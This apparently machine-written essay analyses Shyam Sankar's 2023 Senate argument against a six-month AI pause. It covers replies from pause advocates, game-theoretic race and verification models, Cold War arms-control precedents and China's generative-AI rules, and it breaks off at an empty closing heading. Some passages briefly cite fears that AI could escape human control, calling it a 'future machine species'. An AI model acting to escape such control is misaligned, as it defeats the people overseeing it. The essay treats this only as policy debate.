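# Shyam Sankar's 2023 Senate argument against pausing AI, and the replies to it

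## What Sankar told the Senate, and what he has said since

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. On 19 April 2023 he told a United States Senate subcommittee that a six-month pause in AI development would give the advantage to the country's adversaries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, had called for a pause in an open letter the month before. It asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Sankar's answer was under two hundred words long, and it is still a fair summary of an objection that advocates of a pause have to meet, which is that anyone who pauses will lose ground to those who continue.

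That objection often combines two claims. The first is that the United States should not accept a unilateral pause, in which one country or its companies halt while rivals continue. The second is that nobody can bring the rivals to mutual restraint, in which each accepts a halt or limit on condition that the others keep to it. Someone can believe the first and doubt the second. At the hearing, Sankar addressed only the first, and another witness made the second.

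### The pause letter

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023 and has more than 31,000 signatures. The institute asked "all AI labs to immediately pause" for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that month. It wrote that the pause "should be public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If that could not happen quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

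The institute also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up AI regulators, liability rules, public funding for safety research and a way to track large pools of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models). Other AI research would continue, with more of it aimed at making existing systems safer and more reliable.

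Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered critics. It suggests drawing the line with a cap on the computation used in a single training run. It also admits that the governance measures on the institute's list "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and expresses the hope that a pause would help gather the political will for them.

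### The exchange at the hearing

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity is part of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Department of Defense. It met to hear how the Pentagon could use AI, and discussion of the pause takes up only about four of the 63 pages in the official transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2023). Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired the hearing, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican. Sankar testified alongside Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of Shift5, which works on data and cybersecurity for military vehicles and weapons.

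Rounds brought up the letter himself. He thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He asked all three witnesses whether anyone could expect competitors around the world to consider taking a break, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while Congress looked at policy and everyone else carried on.

Matheny, who spoke first, said that a verifiable international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible" to broker. He was also unsure how the United States would use a pause, or whether it could use one in a way that let democracies lead on norms and standards. He wanted democracies to keep their lead and thought good guardrails would help, because allies were looking to Washington for guidance. He pointed to the American export controls of October 2022, which delayed China's access to advanced chips, as a first step.

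Sankar talked about the harm a pause would do rather than the question about competitors. "What is going to be different in five months and 29 days," he asked, "other than ceding the advantage to the adversary?" The figure is roughly six months less a day, so he meant the end of the pause. He called the pace of the field "breakneck", with breakthroughs that nobody had thought possible arriving every two days. "Perhaps the bigger consequence", he said, concerned the character of the AI itself. China had just drafted rules requiring generative AI models to display "socialist characteristics" and not to enable the overthrow of the state. Sankar said it would be "highly problematic" if models under those constraints became the standard for the world. He concluded that "ceding our nascent advantage here may not be wise".

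Lospinoso agreed and was blunter. He said that a pause was impracticable, that "our adversaries would continue development", and that America would abdicate its leadership on ethics and norms. The phrase about adversaries is Lospinoso's, not Sankar's, though it is often treated as the message of the whole hearing. Lospinoso predicted what rivals would do, whereas Sankar assumed they would continue and asked what the United States would gain by pausing.

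Rounds then gave the only evidence anyone offered about other countries' behaviour. He said that dozens of countries had already put some AI into their weapons, and that loitering munitions had chosen their own targets in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. All three witnesses agreed. But this evidence concerns weapons already in service, and we can infer little from it about who would keep training models larger than GPT-4.

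A few minutes later Senator Eric Schmitt asked what kept the witnesses up at night, and Matheny gave an answer in some tension with his earlier one. He feared new cyber and biological weapons, and thought they would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with American chips. The strongest argument for a pause, he said, was that "our own labs need to get their cybersecurity together" so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. He did not present this as a reply to Sankar, but it can serve as one, because a laboratory that races ahead with weak security makes it easier for rivals to catch up by stealing its models, and six months spent securing them might protect a lead. Lospinoso was less optimistic about security, and said later that keeping models guarded was "a time advantage", since the knowledge would get out at some point.

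Although he opposed a pause, Sankar told Manchin, "I would welcome a regulatory approach to this." He said AI models were brittle, because they seemed magical on tasks that suited them and became "moronic" just outside that range. He therefore wanted regulation to make developers keep testing their models as they upgraded them, with different expectations for health care and defence. He also wanted to hold technology companies accountable for whether workers' wages rose.

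Sankar's (2023) prepared statement, *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, was about procurement and never mentions a pause. He urged the Pentagon to buy AI from commercial firms instead of building its own, to simplify its approvals for new software, and to experiment aggressively with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. "Time is not on our side," he wrote, and he recalled the Manhattan Project and the American response to Sputnik. At the hearing he added that at least 5 per cent of the budget should go on "capabilities that will terrify our adversaries". His well-known remark on the pause was an unscripted answer, so it would be unfair to read it as a fully developed argument.

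### The argument in four premises

It does have a structure, though, and the structure is worth writing out:

1. Rivals will not stop if the United States does.
2. Six months is long enough to matter to the American lead.
3. The time would bring nothing useful in return.
4. The values of the leading country will shape the AI that the rest of the world uses.

If rivals keep going, half a year matters, and nothing useful comes of the extra time, then a unilateral pause does harm and brings no benefit. The premise about values affects how great that harm might be. None of the four premises is about whether rivals could agree to stop together.

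Sankar accepted the assumption in Rounds's question that rivals would not stop. He came closest to giving a reason for it in his reply to Schmitt, when he said of America's adversaries, while discussing how urgently countries adopt AI, that "their survival depends on it" and that they knew this. That would give them a motive to continue, but it does not show that they would still have that motive if they received a credible offer of mutual restraint.

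Sankar said six months matters because the field moves so fast. Half a year is a long time if advances are generational, but "every two days" is a figure of speech, not a measurement. How much a pause would harm the leader also depends on how far behind the rival is and how much of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader.

Sankar used a question to imply that a pause would bring nothing useful, rather than arguing the point. The institute had published its own list of what a pause could be used for, though it doubted, with reason, that laboratories and governments could finish the work in six months. Earlier in the hearing, Sankar had offered some support for his premise. He said that people would "really understand" AI and learn how to test it only by adopting it and red teaming it, which means attacking a system to find its faults. If safety comes from use, halting all work on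 AI would delay safety too. But the institute had asked for a halt in training larger models, which would have left the Pentagon free to spend all six months red teaming GPT-4.

Sankar argued most fully for the premise about values, but even there the evidence supports only half of it. Beijing's rules are a reason to expect political constraints in Chinese models, but not to expect those models to become the world's standard because American laboratories had stopped large training runs until the autumn.

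### A pause by whom?

A quick reply on the letter's behalf is that the institute asked all key actors to pause, while Rounds's question and Sankar's answer concerned a pause by one side. On that reading, Sankar refuted a proposal the institute had not made.

The reply is correct about the letter's wording. "All AI labs" includes Chinese ones, and "all key actors" clearly covers more than American ones. On a close reading, though, the letter contained no plan for mutual restraint. It was addressed first to laboratories, which the institute asked to stop "immediately", before any of them could know whether the others had. The pause "should" include everyone, but no party's halt is conditional on the others joining. The fallback is a moratorium by "governments", but the letter does not specify which ones, or what one should do if another refuses. It calls for a verifiable pause without describing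 how each party would check that the others were complying, and it does not mention China.

In its answers to critics, the institute said its call was addressed to "a very small pool of actors", and the laboratories it named were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The first two are American, and the third is a British subsidiary of Google. If those are the key actors, a pause could include all of them and still leave China free to carry on, which is what worried Rounds and Sankar.

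The institute seems to have seen this. It addressed the question of whether a pause would let other countries catch up, and answered: "A six-month pause is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" It did not say that the other countries would have stopped too. Its answer flatly denies Sankar's second premise, but it gave no estimate of how far behind the others were. The institute added that nobody "wins" by developing powerful systems that may prove uncontrollable, which denies that the lead is worth having on those terms. So the quick reply corrects a misreading of the letter but does not fully answer Sankar's objection. If American laboratories had done as the letter asked and Chinese ones had not, the pause would have been unilateral, and its advocates would have needed to show that the lost time was acceptable.

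### Palantir's interest

Palantir makes money when armed forces adopt AI. *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026), a repost of a Fox News interview with Sankar, lists the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and major manufacturers among Palantir's customers. Sankar's 2023 written statement presented Army Vantage, a data platform that Palantir supplies to the US Army, as a model. He also advised buying from commercial firms, which include Palantir. Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he argued it was in the "national interest" for AI companies to work with the Pentagon.

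Palantir's interest is real, but the pause proposed in the letter would have affected the company indirectly. Its business with the Pentagon is putting AI to use, and the institute had exempted the use of existing systems from its pause. Palantir relies on other companies for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. "We work with both frontier labs," Sankar told the newsletter *Stratechery* in October 2026. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the interview. A halt in training would have affected the quality of the models Palantir could offer, and perhaps the public mood.

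A speaker's interest in the outcome does not refute the argument. The four premises are true or false whoever states them, and Matheny, who had no software to sell, was as doubtful about a pause as Sankar was. An interest does justify more care with claims that rest on the speaker's word alone, such as the rate at which breakthroughs arrive. The same applies to the AI laboratories. *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the business channel CNBC on 17 September 2026 that the laboratories talk about catastrophe because they want the government to cap their liability. He may be right about their motive, but their warnings could still be sound.

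### Sankar and Karp in 2026

Sankar has kept his 2023 conclusion but changed much of his argument for it. In July 2026 he told Fox News that the immediate obstacles to American AI were electricity supply and the backlash against data centres. He ranked both above China's own advances, according to *The biggest threat in America's race with China isn't Beijing* (Phillips, 2026). "The only threat to AI generating prosperity for America is suicide, not homicide," he said. In the Fox News television clip *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on the US-China AI race*, he describes the race as a contest to get economic value out of AI models, not just to build them. In the *Stratechery* interview he said that Chinese laboratories were behind the frontier for now.

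These remarks partly support his case against a pause and partly weaken it. He presumably sees a pause as one form of the suicide he has in mind, and he told Bloomberg the same year that turning away from AI would be as grave a mistake as "turning our back on the atom in the 70s". But if the rival is behind, and if the country that uses AI best will win, then six months without larger training runs would do less harm than he suggested in 2023, when he called the American advantage "nascent".

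The larger change came in September, after several AI researchers had resigned over safety and their warnings had been widely reported. In a post on X, Sankar blamed the panic on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risks of AI seriously. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) covered the post alongside President Trump's description of the same fears as a "hoax", and *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (Bolt, 2026) reported it with approval. On Fox News that month, Sankar attributed the push for a slowdown to a "cult-like belief", according to the profile *Shyam Sankar* on the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI.

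He repeated the charge on the CBS programme "Face the Nation" on 11 October, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He said that many of the people building AI had filled a "god-shaped hole" with "the machine God of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task). He spoke of "mass psychosis" and told a story about researchers who had taken up smoking to show their faith that AI would cure cancer. *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) centres on that story. In *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, Gruber (2026) quoted the passage and enjoyed it, but noted that Sankar had not named any of the researchers.

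This is weak evidence against a pause, because it concerns why people hold a belief, not whether the belief is true. Sankar made a more solid point in the same CBS interview, when he told the industry, "You cannot abdicate this idea that designing safe products is your job." In Constantin's summary, he told *Stratechery* that talk of utopia or extinction rejects human agency, and with it the duty to engineer AI carefully. This fits what he told the Senate about brittle models and constant testing. He treats the danger of AI as one of product faults that engineers can find and fix while the work goes on. The signatories of the pause letter instead feared systems that their own makers could not control, a possibility Sankar said nothing about in 2023.

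Karp shares Sankar's conclusion, but the difference between their positions matters more to the question of a pause. IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 he warned in North Carolina that being left behind in AI may be a greater danger to countries than the technology's possible ill effects. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026), a short item in Chinese dated 13 September, reports that Karp considers advocates of a pause out of touch with reality because they are in effect proposing to let the adversary win, but that he would strongly favour a complete pause if there were no adversaries.

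Karp's objection, then, depends on the premise that rivals will not stop. By his own account, most of it would go if he were shown a form of mutual restraint he could trust. Sankar's 2023 objection would also weaken, although he would still want to know how the time would be used. His autumn 2026 objection would not, because someone who thinks the fear itself is a delusion has no reason to pause, even if rivals do too.

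## When a pause gives up a lead: models of the race

A small game shows how much depends on this difference between Karp and Sankar. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A two-country game

Two countries compete for a prize worth 100. If both pause, each gets 50. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both race, each gets 50. But if at least one country races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the expected payoffs in those cases are multiplied by 1 − *p*.

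| Risk of disaster (*p*) | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Both race | Pause while the other races | Chance of detection that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 8 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 50 | 54 | 30 | 6 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 5 | none needed |

If there is no risk of disaster, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, they end up exactly where they would have if both had paused, so they have nothing to gain by negotiating a pause. This row matches the view of someone who thinks the fear of AI is "mass psychosis."

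At a risk of 0.2, racing is still each side's best choice. A side that races gets 72 rather than 50 if the other pauses, and 40 rather than 8 if the other races. So both race and get 40, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Karp's position fits it well.

When *p* is 0.5, a country that races while its rival pauses gets 45, less than the 50 it would get if both paused. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both sides expect it. This is true whenever *p* is above 4/9, the point at which 90(1 − *p*) equals 50. Mutual racing is also stable at 0.5, though, because a country that pauses alone gets 5 instead of 25.

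The chance of detection can partly replace fear as a reason to keep the agreement. If one side races in secret, the other may find out and start racing too. At a risk of 0.2, the side that cheats gets 72 if it goes undetected and 40 if it is caught, compared with 50 for keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore becomes the worse choice, on average, once the chance of detection exceeds about 69%.

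Sankar is right about a unilateral pause in every row of the table, because a country that stops while its rival continues gets a fifth of what it would get by racing. The case for mutual restraint depends on how much risk each side sees and how likely each is to catch the other cheating.

These results depend on two simplifications: one racer is as dangerous as two, and disaster is no worse than getting nothing. If a second racer added to the danger, stopping alone could be the better choice, but only if the second racer cut the chance of avoiding disaster by more than four-fifths. If disaster is as bad as the whole prize is good (−100), the switch comes at a 21% chance of disaster instead of 44%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this last point with slightly different payoffs, where a 10% chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint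 stable if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found the same division in general terms. They compare the shared cost of a rushed AGI with the gain from rushing, which is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the value of being first instead of second. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, where restraint and racing are both stable. RAND published the report, and the authors thank Matheny for his support. They conclude that the two countries could cooperate if they shared an assessment of the danger and could verify each other's conduct, which is less bleak than Matheny's "close to impossible."

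They also let the game run over many rounds, ending when AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because players can expect later rounds in which to punish anyone who cheats. By that logic, 2023 was a better time to seek an agreement than just before AGI arrives.

Some models support Sankar's argument more strongly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But that formula has no term for disaster, which makes it a version of the first row. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. The same happens in the two-country game if a country assumes its rival will race. The disaster then threatens the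 country whether or not it races, so it has no effect on the country's choice. It affects that choice only under an agreement that makes each side's restraint depend on the other's.

### The reply that an uncontrolled AI is no prize

Pause advocates object to the word "prize". The Future of Life Institute had said that nobody "wins" with uncontrollable AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, was blunter in November 2024, when Euronews (2024) quoted him calling the contest with China "just a suicide race". He said in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) that whoever gets AGI first "is going to lose control to this future machine species".

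In the game, this is a claim that *p* is high. If it is true, mutual restraint is much easier to sustain, but a unilateral pause is still not worthwhile, because a machine built in Beijing would escape control just as surely as one built in California. The institute seems to have thought of the race as a coordination game in which the players are stuck in the worse equilibrium. It wrote that the laboratories themselves "would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure to continue".

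In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the main premise for racing is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then racing to build it risks war between great powers as well as loss of control over the AI. They also think the race would undermine liberal democracy, which is relevant to Sankar's fear about whose values AI will carry.

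Beijing may, however, judge the risk to be lower than Washington does. Suppose Washington puts it at 0.5 and Beijing at 0.2. If America paused, Beijing would still race, for a payoff of 72 instead of 50, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. American concern alone would therefore not prevent a race. An agreement would need the 69% chance of detection that deters the less worried side, however worried the other is.

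Neither side has good evidence about what Beijing believes. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest, and that this is becoming likelier because people increasingly fear losing control. But their evidence is mostly Western, including polls of Americans, an American executive order and a British summit. They leave the question of differing beliefs to future work. The LessWrong post mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control", but notes that a layperson can hardly tell what to make of it.

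Roussel and colleagues find an apparent exception to Sankar's rule. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas imply that two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little technical uncertainty, will each pause alongside the other if they consider losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each will pause alone only if that ratio is at least about 8.9. But a leader with an 88% chance of winning at equal speeds will pause alone at a ratio of about 1.4, while its rival will keep racing up to 3.6. Between those two ratios, it is rational for the leader to pause and for the laggard to keep racing. Pausing in this model, though, means developing with maximum caution, and a state that does so can still finish first, so it is closer to a slowdown than to the halt Sankar was asked about.

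### Where the risk comes from

The two-country game takes the risk as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed how the race itself can create that risk. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to apply. Safety slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Each team therefore cuts its precautions a little in response to the others, until no team gains by cutting further.

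In the model, the danger depends heavily on enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team's success. Suppose two teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and differences in skill matter as much as differences in caution. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity take full precautions.

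The paper's more surprising result is that the risk rises from a half to two-thirds if the two hostile teams learn their own skill levels. This complicates the case for arms control, which relies on each side knowing what the other is doing. It is not a direct objection, though, because the teams learn about ability, not compliance with an agreement. The model includes no agreement, so it does not test a pause either. The paper does suggest that talk of adversaries and survival can itself add to the danger.

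### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Sankar's objection was about time, which a one-shot game leaves out. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes it in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and knowledge to those behind it. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the follower gets closer.

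Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, which helps a leader that stops. In a simplified case, the leader is 6 units ahead and the follower advances 1 unit a month, with 0.8 coming from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once the leader has stopped and the gap has fallen to 3 units, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, and the follower's speed drops to 0.6. Near the end, almost all of its progress comes from its own research. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its initial speed.

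Gan's full calibration takes both the six-month lag and the 12 months needed to catch up again from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan worked out how much diffusion would reconcile the two figures and found that it would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The model shows how both figures could be true but doesn't establish that they are.

In the simplified case, a leader that pauses alone for six months is still ahead at the end, as the Future of Life Institute said it would be, but its lead shrinks from 6 units to about 1.9. Sankar's phrase "ceding the advantage" would therefore apply to about two-thirds of the lead.

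In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research does not slow as it closes the gap. A six-month halt would therefore give up the whole lead weeks before the halt ended. Whether China resembles this follower or one with less compute depends on its chips and the measured gaps between AI models, and can't be settled with a game-theoretic model.

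The model also gives some support to Matheny's two suggestions, better laboratory security and controls on chips. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by 1.3 months.

It offers an answer to Sankar's question about what would be different at the end of a pause. If the leader halts for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If it spends those months serving customers instead, the probability is 71% and it loses the lead. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on how the leader uses the time. The large improvement also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the safety pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

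### The clock on an agreement

Opponents of a treaty tend to base their case on speed. In a 2024 essay quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "breakout" from an arms-control deal would be too easy. Hunter Ash, whom the post also quotes, argues that a country cannot build its own AI in retaliation once a rival has switched one on. Both describe a secret advance, in which a party to an agreement breaks it by continuing development and hides the work. Whether the advance succeeds depends on the response window, the time the other country has to act before the advance becomes decisive.

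Gan's main result is that this window shrinks even if both sides comply. During an agreed pause, neither country's models improve, so the visible gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year, and 5.74 months if it started after two.

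Monitoring has to work within that window, at a price the countries will pay. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. (The same calculation gave 69% in the two-country game.) Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, because that is what it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed price, that buys inspections that would take 18 months on average to expose a secret programme, and 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of exposing it.

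So the critical value is 6.89 months. The response window falls below it at month 18.9, after which enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the two countries can sustain cooperation until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the critical value rises to 13.8 months, and no agreement can start because the response window is never that long. Gan wrote the paper with proposals like Plan A in mind. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scheme for a five-year American and Chinese pause, and on these numbers such a scheme would need cheaper monitoring or further terms. For example, adding verified, matched safety research in both countries extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

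A mutual pause of six months looks much easier. With the 12-month follower, the scheduled restart always comes before a follower that cheats could overtake the leader, even if nobody detects the cheating. The leader would keep a smaller lead. By Gan's formula, a follower with equal compute could get ahead before the pause ended if it began advancing secretly in roughly the first two months. Deterring such a rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that at the baseline price.

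Sankar's side can draw further support from the paper. Deterrence at 32% means that a country that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three, and a defence department might reasonably want better odds. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, as it does in the RAND one, so the mathematics shows that cooperation is possible but gives neither side a reason to expect it.

Rules that slow only one country can do harm. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk. When the leader has no rival, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but when a rival is racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late, when models are most capable, and lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous point. A steadier restraint, with a small fixed share of compute for research and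 a quarter for safety, lowers the global chance to 41%. The result is therefore a stronger argument against badly timed rules than against restraint in general.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the national payoffs are assumed, so these dates are not forecasts. When Gan uses the scenario's own much higher risks in the game, the leader is at first too afraid of a race to respond to a breakout, so its threat to respond deters nobody. Cooperation is then sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The scenario also describes a later stage of AI than the one the Senate was discussing. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Half of the progress comes in the last three months. Losing six months near the end of such a period could set a country back much further than losing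 six months just after GPT-4.

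## What rivals have done: arms control and AI since 2023

Racing and restraint can both be stable in these models, so we need other evidence of which one real rivals choose. Sankar assumed that adversaries will not stop. The United States and the Soviet Union tested that assumption several times during the Cold War, with mixed results.

### Three Cold War agreements

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing, and the United States set off more than thirty explosions in the Pacific that spring and summer. In August, however, the two countries offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open in Geneva, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, set off two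 more bombs in the first days of November, and then stopped. All three countries refrained from testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, each relying on its own instruments to detect foreign explosions.

The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, after months of secret preparation, with a series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

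This record supports Sankar on the unilateral pause, since nobody matched the Soviet one. But it also shows that rivals stopped testing for far longer than six months once each side's halt depended on the other's. Encouragingly, in 1963 the three countries went on to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside, but not underground. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the American Foreign Service Association, traces the first impetus for real arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which shook the leaders of both countries. Washington and Beijing have not yet had a comparable scare over AI. A training run is also harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, so a country might break an AI moratorium for some time before anyone knew.

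The Biological Weapons Convention went much worse. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, including the Soviet Union, promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they could keep germs for vaccines and other peaceful work. The convention did not require routine inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

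The Soviet Union expanded its programme instead. It set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the work only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

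That secret advance lasted most of two decades, while the response windows in Gan's model last months. Permitted and forbidden work can go on in the same data centre, as in a germ laboratory, so a bare promise to pause AI would invite the same abuse. Still, the United States seems to have lost little by giving up its weapons before the Soviet Union signed anything. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, but the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that paused AI alone couldn't count on a similar deterrent if a lead in AI turned out to be decisive.

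The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections, unlike the other two. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years each country could also keep a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors could check large containers as they left, but had no right to move freely around the factory.

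Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. That delay fits the complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process of arms control (NIPP 2026). Wolfsthal (2020) is more favourable, and says in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. The INF Treaty's dates support Wolfsthal's view more, since the missiles were eliminated while inspectors were there and the alleged breach came to light after they had left.

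An AI pause would still be harder to verify. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers cut them up, whereas anyone can copy a trained model. Both superpowers also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have upset the balance of power. If one hidden AI project could, each country will want much stronger proof that the others have paused.

### Why such agreements are rare

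Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries may fail to reach an arms control agreement even if neither wants a race. To trust an agreement, a country must see enough of its rival's weapons programme to be sure of compliance. But what it sees may also reveal where the rival is weak and how to attack it. If proving compliance takes more openness than a country can safely allow, the two sides will go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

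The arrangement at Votkinsk avoided the problem because a check at the gate revealed the size of a missile and little else. An equivalent for AI is harder to imagine. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is training might also learn how the laboratory does it, or find a way to steal the model. This supports Matheny's "close to impossible" more than it supports Sankar, because it means that two governments that would both like to stop may still fail to agree. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the technical problem is important but turns to the political question of why adversaries negotiate at all. Applying that question to AI means asking what Beijing wants.

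### China's rules on generative AI

Sankar's evidence about China was a set of draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published for comment eight days earlier, on 11 April 2023. They required the output of generative AI to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and forbade content that subverted state power or promoted the overthrow of the socialist system. Sankar got the phrase slightly wrong, as "socialist characteristics", but his summary was fair, though incomplete. The draft also prohibited discrimination, made providers responsible for the legality of their training data, and required a security assessment before a service opened to the public. If a model produced banned content, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat.

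The final rules, in force from 15 August 2023, kept the political requirement and relaxed much of the rest. Providers had to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their training data, whereas the draft had required them to guarantee it. The regulators dropped the three-month deadline. Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needed a security assessment. The regulators also exempted companies and research institutes that developed generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

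Beijing was regulating only what its own public could use, but it showed that it would delay Chinese companies for the sake of political control. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public only at the end of August, once it had approval. The delay applied only to release, so laboratories could keep training larger models. A government willing to slow its companies for one purpose might do so for another, though a halt in training would be a much bigger sacrifice.

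### How far behind are Chinese models?

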